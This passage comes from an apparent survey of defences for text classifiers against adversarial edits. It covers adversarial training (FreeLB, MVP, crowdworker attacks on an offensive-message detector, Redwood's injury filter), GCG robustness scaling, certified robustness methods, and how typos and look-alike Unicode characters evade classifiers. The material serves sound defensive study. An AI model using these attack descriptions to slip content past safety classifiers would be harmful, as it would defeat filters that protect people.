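Invalid edits also cause problems because training assumes that every edited text keeps its original label. If a program replaces "dreadful" with "superb" and still labels the review negative, the classifier trains on a wrong label. Training with a version of A2T that took its substitutes from a masked language model lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary short reviews from 85.4% to 83.8%. With embedding-based synonyms, accuracy was 85.6%. Yoo and Qi blame substitutes that fit the sentence but change its meaning. Human readers found the same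 problem in edits by BAE and CLARE, which also use masked language models.

### Moving embeddings instead of swapping words

Another approach leaves the words alone and shifts their embeddings. If E stands for all the embeddings in a text, the inner step becomes

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, E + δ, y).

The shift, δ, has as many coordinates as E. Its length, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares, and ε is the maximum length. Embeddings can move by tiny amounts, so the program can follow the gradient directly:

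1. It starts with a small random δ.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and moves δ a fixed distance in that direction.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, it shortens δ to ε.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken K steps.

This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it climbs towards a higher loss. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training can take several times as long as usual. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses this to average the parameter gradients from all K steps before updating the model once, so the model learns from K shifted versions of each text instead of only the last one.

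Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than security. FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and a large RoBERTa model's score from 88.5 to 88.8. Even these small gains are surprising, because adversarial training has lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by as much as 10 to 15 points. FreeLB remains a common baseline, and *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses it with three steps.

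Zhu and colleagues call this adversary strictly stronger than one limited to real words, because it can reach positions that no word occupies. That is true only if ε is large enough to also reach the substitute words. In the toy model, where a word's embedding is its weight, "dreadful" and "dire" are 2.1 apart. Making both swaps requires a shift of √(2.1² + 1.2²), or 2.4. Training with an ε of 0.5 would never reach either substitute.

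Li and colleagues found that this mattered in practice. They removed the limit on δ, took more steps (30 for news stories and 10 for film reviews), and called the method FreeLB++. On long film reviews, where attacks could change at most 10% of the words, BERT's accuracy was as follows.

| Training method | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
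| Generated examples added | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

On news stories, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps and fell with more. Li and colleagues suggest that it fell because the shifted embeddings no longer resembled the original text. In the toy model, a shift of 2.5 cancels "dreadful", so a classifier that learns to ignore shifts of that size also learns to ignore the word.

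It is also unclear how much FreeLB++ helps in general. On a collection of news stories, Li and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 51.5%. Raman and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa on the same collection, and accuracy rose only from 42.9% to 46.9%. The two tests used different models and attack settings, either of which could explain the gap.

### Changing how the model is fine-tuned

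Raman and colleagues' method, MVP (model-tuning via prompts), makes a classifier more robust without any adversarial examples. Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into a classifier by adding an output layer with random weights and training the whole network. MVP instead uses the model's existing ability to fill gaps. It adds a phrase and a gap, such as "This movie is ___", to a movie review and compares the model's scores for words that stand for each label, such as "great" for positive. It averages the scores over several phrases. Training adjusts all the model's parameters.

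The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler. "One-step" training shifts the embeddings once per update.

| Training method | Film-review sentences | News stories | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.2% | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one-step adversarial training | 44.0% | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 43.4% | 46.9% | 37.2% |
| MVP | 46.9% | 51.5% | 42.9% |
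| MVP, one-step adversarial training | 53.8% | 62.7% | 52.2% |

MVP alone beat both kinds of adversarial training on all three tasks. On news stories, one-step adversarial training scored 4.8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, MVP scored 8.6 points higher, and the two together scored 19.8 points higher. Accuracy on unedited text stayed about the same. MVP took about twice as much computation as ordinary training, while Raman and colleagues estimated that the earlier adversarial methods took five to ten times as much.

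Further tests suggest that the random output layer is part of the problem. Adding random parameters to MVP made it much less robust, and the ordinary classifier became more robust when one of its random layers was removed. Without pretraining, the two methods were about equally robust. The choice of label words hardly mattered, since "jack" and "jill" worked about as well as words with a suitable meaning. MVP's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the task the model learned in pretraining.

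### Training on edits made by people

People can try edits that a program's search rules don't allow. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had crowdworkers attack a BERT classifier that detects offensive messages. The workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and began the next round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

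Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries for each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The requirement to beat both the original classifier and the latest one explains little of the drop, because the original caught only about 2% of the messages that the latest one missed in the second round, and about 4% in the third.

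For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to beat a classifier. These messages were used to test whether training on the attacks improved the model more than training on the same amount of ordinary data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags).

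| Test messages | Original classifier | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages by workers | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero because workers could submit only messages that it missed. Training on attacks clearly helped against further attacks of the same kind, but it made the classifier worse on the Wikipedia comments used in its original training. Recall on those comments rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. The retrained classifier flagged too many harmless messages, probably because workers supplied only offensive messages that the classifier had missed, never harmless ones that it had flagged by mistake. The safe messages in the new training data came from ordinary conversations.

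The protection also weakened when workers wrote replies to an existing conversation instead of single messages. In this fourth round, their average score rose to 2.89. The classifier received only the reply, whose meaning often depended on the earlier messages. Dinan and colleagues then trained a version that also took the earlier messages as input, which raised the F1 score on these replies from 59.0 to 66.4.

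### Edits that change the right label

People can also write counterfactual edits, which change the true label on purpose. The editor alters as few words as possible and records the new label. For example, the toy review could become "The plot is superb and the middle is gripping, and the dog is funny", with the label "positive".

Such pairs show the model which words matter. Suppose that 80 training reviews contain the word "plot" and 60 of them are negative. A classifier may learn to treat "plot" as a sign of a negative review, although the word does not indicate quality. If an editor writes an opposite version of each review and leaves "plot" in place, the word appears in 80 negative and 80 positive reviews and no longer predicts the label. The words that differ within each pair, such as "dreadful" and "superb", still predict it.

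Adversarial edits therefore train a model to keep its answer when "dreadful" is replaced with "dire", while counterfactual edits train it to change its answer when "dreadful" is replaced with "superb". A model trained only on adversarial edits may become overstable, like the reading comprehension models that Jia and Liang tested. If it is trained only on counterfactual edits, it may still give "dire" too little weight because the word doesn't appear in its training texts.

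Counterfactual edits take a lot of work because a person has to confirm that the label has changed. When an automatic attack mistakenly replaces a word with its opposite, it creates a counterfactual text with the wrong label. Such errors probably harmed the version of A2T that used a masked language model.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used human attacks to test how close adversarial training could bring a classifier to never failing. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a harmless task to stand in for those where a single failure could be catastrophic. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. For the classifier, they first trained a DeBERTa model with 304 million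 parameters on 166,210 labelled examples based on fan fiction.

The researchers then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each one.

| Round | How they made the examples | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote stories by hand | 1,492 |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples | 12,514 |
| 3 | Contractors rewrote stories with an editing tool | 4,904 |

In the first and third rounds, contractors could submit a story if they thought it contained an injury but the classifier assigned a probability below 5% to there being one. In the second, the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted. Other people then labelled all the examples. The researchers removed one ordinary example for each new one, so the amount of training data stayed constant and any improvement had to come from the kind of example.

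The editing tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements from a masked language model, ranked by how far each would lower the classifier's score. The contractor still had to judge whether the story contained an injury. The table shows the average time, in minutes, that contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

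| Classifier | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool, but a contractor with the tool could still find one in the final classifier in less than half an hour. Most of the failures that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so they were mostly old weaknesses that training had not fixed rather than new ones it had created.

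Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The original classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples in the test set, and the later versions missed three, two and two. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

The low miss rate came mainly from a very strict threshold. The final classifier rejected any continuation with more than a 0.18% probability of injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. These rejections did little damage because the language model could write another continuation, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. The same threshold would be far more harmful in a classifier that sorts people's own texts, because the system can't generate a replacement for a text it wrongly rejects.

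One researcher rated the severity of ten failures of each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and those of the later versions were milder on average. In the worst failure of the original classifier, a character had lost a hand, while the worst of the final one only implied a death, by having a character meet her father in the afterlife. But the sample was small, and Ziegler and colleagues could still construct more direct failures themselves.

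Redwood later said that its first announcement of the project had been too positive. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random stories or removed the worst failures. A team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote an ending that plainly described a violent death, but the final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury.

The team suggested several reasons. Contractors had tried to push the score as low as possible, which produced many borderline injuries and few obvious ones for the classifier to learn from. The researchers had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep repeating a trick that worked. Some of the apparent gain may have come from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks instead of getting better at detecting injuries. It had not learned its training attacks well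 either, since at a threshold of 50% it classified more than 99% of new rewrites as harmless. The team did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work, because larger models and more frequent updates might have done better.

### Whether larger models are more robust

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested how model size affects robustness in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses gradients to improve them, much as HotFlip does. The added tokens are usually gibberish that leaves the true label unchanged, so the results may not apply to synonym swaps.

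Making a model larger did not, by itself, reliably protect it. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. In each round, the researchers added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation overall, because each round required more.

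*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used the same spam data to measure this relationship. It counted the training examples needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% without lowering ordinary accuracy by more than 2 points. The number of examples was proportional to N^(−0.42) for a model with N parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent from −0.52 to −0.31. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 38% as many examples. If each example takes ten times as much computation, adversarial training takes about 3.8 times as much in total. Pretraining a Pythia model of that size takes about ten times as much, so adversarial training uses less computation relative to pretraining as models grow.

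An attacker can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double their computation on the same model. Larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of defence, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage by increasing model size and adversarial training together. This extrapolates from models that are small by current standards.

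### Whether training protects against other attacks

A developer rarely knows which attack a classifier will face. In Howe and colleagues' tests, training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that needs no gradients. Training on random added tokens, a weak attack, helped much less against GCG. GCG still succeeded against small models up to about 75% of the time, down from over 95%, and large models improved even less. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, too, no model of any size trained on random tokens reached the 10% target against GCG.

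Protection also depended on where the attack added its tokens. The models had trained on attacks that added tokens at the end of the text. When the tokens were instead added 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, but small ones lost much of it. When the tokens were added at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared more kinds of training and attack. It studied models that give texts a score instead of a label, including a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. An attacker could edit an irrelevant passage up to 512 times to bring it to the top of the results, or insert an unrelated sentence into a highly relevant passage to raise its score. The table shows the average number of edits needed, with failed attempts counted as 512,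 and the success rate of the inserted sentences.

| Reranker's training | Edits needed by HotFlip | Edits needed by a masked language model | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Random changes to letters and words | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip edits | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Shifted embeddings | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All four combined | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

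Training the reranker on one kind of word change gave it some protection against other kinds, but almost none against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with word changes. Combining all four kinds of training protected it against both kinds of attack, and its average performance on ordinary searches rose from 61.5 to 62.4.

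The combined training slowed attacks more than it prevented them. With up to 512 edits allowed, the masked language model still brought 92.4% of the irrelevant passages to the top, compared with 93.8% before. Tamber and colleagues warn that tests that allow fewer edits can make a model look more robust than it is, because an attack that runs out of edits counts as a failure even if a few more would have succeeded.

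## Proving that no allowed edit changes the label

A classifier may survive an attack only because the attack missed an edit that would have changed the label. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tried every allowed edit against a character-level network that labelled short film reviews. An editor could make up to three typos, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. After adversarial training, the network's accuracy was 74.9% against HotFlip but only 25.8% against exhaustive search. For example, HotFlip found no way to change the label of "you've seen them a million times", although replacing "seen" with "sern" changes it.

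The gap was much smaller for synonym swaps, at 76.8% against 74.6%, probably because there were fewer edits to miss. Three swaps gave at most 5,136 versions of a review, while three typos gave up to 1.4 million.

### What a certificate states

A certificate is a proof about one text x and one set of allowed edits A(x). It states that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in A(x),

where f(x) is the label that the classifier chooses. Nobody has to guess how the editor will search, because the proof covers every version in the set. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof succeeds.

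Checking every allowed version of a text can also prove that none changes the label, but this is rarely feasible. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the median long film review had 10^31 allowed versions, and the largest number was 10^271. Practical methods therefore calculate a limit on how much any version could lower the model's confidence in the correct label. The limit usually overestimates the drop, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a harmful edit exists. A model's accuracy against the worst allowed edits lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy after the best known attack.

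### Interval bound propagation

The first certificates for neural text classifiers used interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range. In the toy sentiment model, a word's range runs from the lowest to the highest weight among its allowed substitutes. The last column shows a second model, which treats the synonyms of "dreadful" and "boring" more consistently.

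| | Lowest weight | Highest weight | Highest weight, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" and its synonyms | -2.5 | -0.4 | -1.2 |
| "boring" and its synonyms | -1.5 | -0.3 | -0.9 |
| "funny" and its synonyms | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Score of the review | -3.2 | +0.5 | -0.9 |

In the first model, the score can reach +0.5, which is above zero, so "negative" is not certified. In the second model, the score can't rise above -0.9, so the label is certified for every combination of listed synonyms, and confidence in "negative" never falls below 0.711.

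A neural network needs the same calculation at every layer:

1. For each word, find the lowest and highest value of every embedding coordinate among the allowed substitutes. These ranges form a box around the substitutes' embeddings.
2. For each unit in the next layer, calculate the highest possible input by multiplying positive weights by the upper ends of the ranges and negative weights by the lower ends. Swap the ends to get the lowest input.
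3. Apply the unit's activation function to both results. This is valid for functions that never decrease.
4. Continue to the logits. The label is certified if the lowest logit for the right label is above the highest logit for every other label.

With Jia and colleagues' method, proving that no allowed edit changes a text's label takes about as much computation as classifying the text twice. They certified 1,000 long reviews in 5 seconds, whereas the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

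### Why the bounds loosen

The bound is exact in the toy model because both ends of each range are values of real words. In a network, the box also contains points that match no word, such as one that takes its first coordinate from "dire" and its second from "awful".

Interval arithmetic also bounds each number separately, even when two numbers depend on the same word. Suppose one unit outputs h and another outputs 1 − h, with h between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic adds two ranges of [0, 1] and gets [0, 2]. The next layer may widen this range further. If every layer doubled the excess width, 12 layers would multiply it by 4,096. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, a 2022 paper that introduces a method called CISS, tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result for this reason.

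A box lets every word change at once, so limiting the number of swaps requires a further approximation. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues took all the versions with one swap and multiplied their distance from the original by the number of swaps allowed. In the toy model, the largest single swap adds 2.1 to the score. The upper bound for one swap is -3.0 + 2.1 = -0.9, which certifies the label. For two swaps the bound is -3.0 + 2 × 2.1 = +1.2, although the highest-scoring real pair, "dire" and "slow", reaches only +0.3.

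Developers can tighten the bounds through training. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the loss, and gradually widened the ranges during training. They also trained the network to transform the word embeddings so that synonyms fit more tightly into a box. The table gives accuracy for a convolutional network on long film reviews.

| Training | Unedited reviews | After genetic attack | Certified |
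|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random synonym swaps added | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The certificate and the attack together place the last network's true robustness within a range of only 0.8 points. This came with an 8-point drop in accuracy on unedited reviews, and training took two to four times as long.

A simpler idea is to give all synonyms the same embedding, so that swapping them has no effect. Jia and colleagues tested this and found that chains of near-synonyms put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

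### Voting over random synonyms

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth by treating the classifier as a black box. A program makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and takes the most common label. Whatever happens inside the network, an edit to the original text can change each label's share of the vote by no more than it changes the distribution of copies.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes copies of a text by replacing each word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words, and the classifier's labels for the copies are counted as votes. Synonyms have overlapping sets. Suppose that "dreadful" and "boring" are the only words in a text with synonyms, and that the set for "dreadful" shares at least 90 of its 100 words with the set for any of its synonyms, while the set for "boring" shares at least 95. The mixtures of copies made from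 the original and edited texts then overlap by at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so an editor can change any label's share of the vote by at most 14.5 percentage points. Because "negative" could lose that much while the other label gains it, "negative" must lead by more than 29 points, which means winning more than 64.5% of the vote, to guarantee that no allowed edit changes the label.

Larger sets overlap more but preserve less of the text's meaning. With 20 words per set, a convolutional network labelled 88.5% of long film reviews correctly and had a certified accuracy of 65.6%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000, they were 67.5% and 65.1%, so nearly every correct label was certified but far fewer labels were correct.

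The method also worked with BERT, reaching a certified accuracy of 87.35%, far above ordinary BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. But the guarantee covers only swaps from the defender's synonym list. If "grim" isn't listed as a synonym for "dreadful", replacing "dreadful" with "grim" could still change the label.

### Masking most of the text

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, a method that doesn't need a list of allowed replacements. RanMASK hides a large random share of the words in each copy of the text and trains the classifier on the words that remain. The certificate covers any replacement of up to d words, including misspellings and words that appear in no dictionary.

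Take a text of 100 words, of which each copy keeps 10, and an editor who changes 5. The probability that a copy hides all five changed words is

C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) = 0.584,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Such a copy is identical whether it comes from the original or the edited text, so the classifier gives it the same label. Only the other 41.6% of copies can change their votes. In the worst case they all voted for the right label and all switch. The right label keeps its majority if its original share of the vote exceeds 0.5 + 0.416 = 0.916.

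Zeng and colleagues tightened this by noting that some of those copies had voted for the wrong label already and can't be lost. Let p be the right label's share of the whole vote, and β its share among copies that keep at least one of the changed positions. The condition becomes

p − β × 0.416 > 0.5.

They found that β was on average almost equal to p, and used p in its place. The required share then falls to 0.5 / 0.584, or 0.857.

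This step weakens the proof, however, because the average was over randomly chosen positions, and an editor will choose the positions that matter most. Copies that keep "dreadful" probably vote "negative" more often than copies that hide it. Suppose p is 0.87 and every copy containing a changed position had voted correctly. Then β is 1 and the guaranteed share is only 0.454, which is less than half, but the looser condition would still have certified the text. The threshold of 0.857 is therefore an estimate that will usually hold, and only the threshold of 0.916 is a guarantee.

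Sampling adds a smaller uncertainty to all smoothing methods, because no program can classify every possible copy. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies and a 95% confidence level.

With 90% of words hidden, RanMASK labelled 91.1% of news stories correctly, and its certificates covered any five changed words for over half of the stories. With 40% hidden, accuracy was 96.2% and the certificates covered one word. RanMASK did less well on sentiment in short film reviews, where certificates for two words required hiding at least 70% of the text. This reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%. At 90%, the classifier did no better than guessing, since most masked copies had lost the one or two words that expressed the opinion. *MaskPure* (2024) estimates its certificates in a similar way, and they covered two words on news stories at masking rates of up to 70%. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking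 to models that rank search results.

RanMASK also did well in ordinary attack tests, but those results may overstate its robustness. Under attack by TextFooler, the news classifier had 55.1% accuracy when it counted the masked copies' votes and 42.7% when it averaged their logits. Vote counts change in jumps, so they give less guidance to an attack that looks for small falls in confidence. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked classifier looked most robust when it used a single copy and became more vulnerable as it averaged over more. The paper concludes that much of the apparent robustness came from disrupting the attack's search. This objection doesn't apply to a certificate, which doesn't depend on how any attack performed.

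### Insertions, deletions and reordering

A certificate that covers only word replacements no longer holds if even one word is inserted, because the insertion shifts every later word. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to four kinds of edit by matching the random changes to each. It shuffles words to certify reordering and replaces words at random, favouring close synonyms, to certify substitution. For deletions it shuffles the words and blanks some of them, and for insertions it shuffles them and adds random noise to their embeddings.

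These certificates measure a reordering by adding up how many places each word moves. A certificate of 100 covers any reordering whose total is below 100.

In that unit, a single deletion can be too large to certify. If an editor deletes the first word of a 50-word text that fills the model's whole input, the other 49 words each move one place and the empty slot moves 49 places to the end, a total of 98. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most 50. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for the same reason, the insertion and deletion certificates can't guarantee the label against even one arbitrary edit in a sequence of more than two words. This is a worst-case result. Deleting a word near the end moves few others, so some deletions may still be covered.

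*CERT-ED* deletes words at random instead of masking them, so copies have no fixed positions to disturb. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, a copy drops five inserted or replaced words with probability 0.9^5, or 0.590. For two labels, the number of edits certified is the largest whole number r for which

0.9^r ≥ 1.5 − p.

Certifying five edits therefore requires a vote share of at least 0.910, close to the strict masking bound of 0.916. The edits can be any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements. Even a unanimous vote certifies only six edits. A higher deletion rate raises this limit but leaves the classifier less text to work with.

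The table shows results for RoBERTa classifiers smoothed in this way, with deletion rates between 80% and 95%.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | Median number of edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories, by topic | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Long film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Email, spam or legitimate | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news, first collection | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
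| Unreliable news, second collection | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Film reviews lost the most accuracy and gained little protection relative to their length. Signs of spam or unreliable news are spread over a whole text, while a review's sentiment can depend on one adjective.

The owner of a classifier sees only the text that arrives, which someone may already have edited. A certificate of six edits for that text means that if the editor made at most six edits, the classifier would have given the original the same label, though that label may be wrong.

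### Certified accuracy beside clean accuracy

The next table compares results on long film reviews, mostly for certificates against synonym swaps. A dash marks a figure that the comparison lacks.

| Method | Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, certified model | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, 2019 | Convolutional | 89% | 81% | 74.2% |
| SAFER, 2020 | Convolutional | – | 88.1% | 81.2% |
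| SAFER, 2020 | BERT | 91% | – | 87.4% |
| CISS, 2022 | BERT | – | – | 76.5% |
| Text-CRS, substitution, 2023 | BERT | 91.5% | – | 89.6% |
| Text-CRS, insertion, 2023 | BERT | 91.5% | – | 90.8% |
| Text-CRS, deletion, 2023 | BERT | 91.5% | – | 91.4% |

The figures rise over time, but they don't all measure the same guarantee. Interval bounds scored 74.2% in the test by Jia and colleagues and 79.7% in the test by Ye and colleagues, who used a different synonym list. CISS scored 76.5% in its own paper and between 82.4% and 84.8% when Zhang and colleagues tested it.

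The figures for Text-CRS are probably the most overstated. Some of its certified accuracies, such as 92.4% for reordering on these reviews, exceed the ordinary model's clean accuracy. That can happen because Zhang and colleagues certified only 500 texts and the two figures come from differently trained models. The table also appears to count certificates of any size. In their plots, certified accuracy falls as the required size grows, then drops abruptly to zero. Jia and colleagues, in contrast, let the editor change every word that had a listed substitute.

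### Growth bounds

A more recent approach limits how steeply a network's output can change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, calculate an upper limit M_j on the slope of the output with respect to each input coordinate j, and a limit T_jk on how fast that slope changes as coordinate k moves. If an edit moves coordinate j by δ_j, the output changes by at most

Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

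In the toy model every slope is always 1, so moving the three words by 2.1, 1.2 and 0.2 raises the score by at most 3.5, from -3.0 to +0.5. Interval bounds give the same result.

Training adds both kinds of limit to the loss, which encourages a smoother network. M_j already limits the slope at every allowed input, so the first sum is a valid limit alone, and adding the second, which is positive, only loosens the guarantee. Any benefit from the second sum must come from how it shapes the network during training.

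Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on a dataset of questions sorted by topic, where the network's clean accuracy was 63.3%. The 90.7% is the network's accuracy under a particle-swarm attack, measured only on texts it had labelled correctly before the attack. Its accuracy under attack on all texts is about 0.633 × 0.907, or 57%. These figures measure resistance to that attack, and the paper's main results include no certified accuracy.

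The comparison with older methods may also use two different denominators. The paper reports 76.0% for interval bounds on film reviews under the genetic attack, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all reviews, including those the model mislabelled. Measured over all reviews, the new method's 83.0% for a convolutional network would become about 66%. The new method currently covers only convolutional and recurrent networks, and only edits that keep the text the same length.

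### Rewriting outside the certified set

Every certificate covers a set of edits that a program can define, such as swaps from a list of synonyms or changes to a limited number of words. People who rewrite a passage freely, as the editors of life stories did, go outside such sets almost at once. Rephrasing one 15-word sentence may take ten or more edits, which is more than any median in the *CERT-ED* table.

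One response is to certify more edits. With 99% of words deleted, the median spam or legitimate email was certified to keep its label under any 25 edits, enough to cover an inserted sentence, but accuracy fell from 98.0% to 84.2%. At the same deletion rate, the median film review was certified against only six edits, and accuracy was 68.0%.

For sentiment, certifying a larger number of word changes isn't desirable. A certificate for any two changed words would require the model to keep the label "negative" even if "superb" and "gripping" replaced "dreadful" and "boring". A certificate based on the number of edits therefore covers overstability (keeping the label when the meaning changes) as well as robustness, and it works best for texts whose label doesn't depend on a few words. Allowing only synonyms from a list avoids most of this conflict but covers far fewer of the edits people make.

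Smoothing may still help beyond the edits it certifies. When TextFooler attacked classifiers of long film reviews, ordinary RoBERTa kept 8.0% accuracy and the *CERT-ED* version kept 54.0%, even though the median certificate covered only two edits. Part of the gain may come from attacks timing out, because the test counted any attack longer than ten minutes as a failure and smoothed classifiers respond slowly. None of these studies had people rewrite passages to fool a certified classifier.

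## Cleaning and screening text before it is classified

A classifier's owner can also defend it without changing the model, by cleaning or screening text before the model reads it. A cleaning program repairs odd characters, spelling or wording. A screening program flags text that someone seems to have edited to mislead the model, but doesn't change it. The owner can use either kind of program with any classifier, including one they can't retrain. Most cleaning programs deal with changes to single characters, which can stop a model from recognizing a word that people can still read.

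### How one misplaced letter hides a word

Suppose a reviewer types "draedful" instead of "dreadful". People read such words easily as long as the first and last letters stay in place, but the toy sentiment model has no entry for "draedful" and gives it a weight of zero, as if the reviewer had deleted the word. The score rises from -3.0 to -0.5, and confidence in "negative" falls from 0.953 to 0.622. If "boring" also becomes "broing", the score rises to +1.0 and confidence falls to 0.269. The synonyms "dire" and "slow" lowered confidence only to 0.426, because both have some negative weight.

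Models such as BERT split a word that isn't in their vocabulary into smaller pieces that are. In a film review, a tokeniser might keep "dreadful" whole but split "draedful" into "dr", "aed" and "ful", which reveal little about the film. Look-alike characters have the same effect. The Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that looks like the Latin "a" but has a different character code, so "dreadful" written with it looks normal to a reader but isn't in the tokeniser's vocabulary. Unicode, the standard that assigns these codes, also includes characters that take up no visible space, and placing one inside a word can break it up in the same way.

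In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that classifiers that read word pieces were more vulnerable to misspellings than those that read whole words, even though a misspelling leaves some pieces intact. They added, dropped, swapped or replaced letters inside longer words of film-review sentences, searching for the typo that did the most harm. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers.

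| What the model reads | No typos | One typo per sentence | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Whole words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

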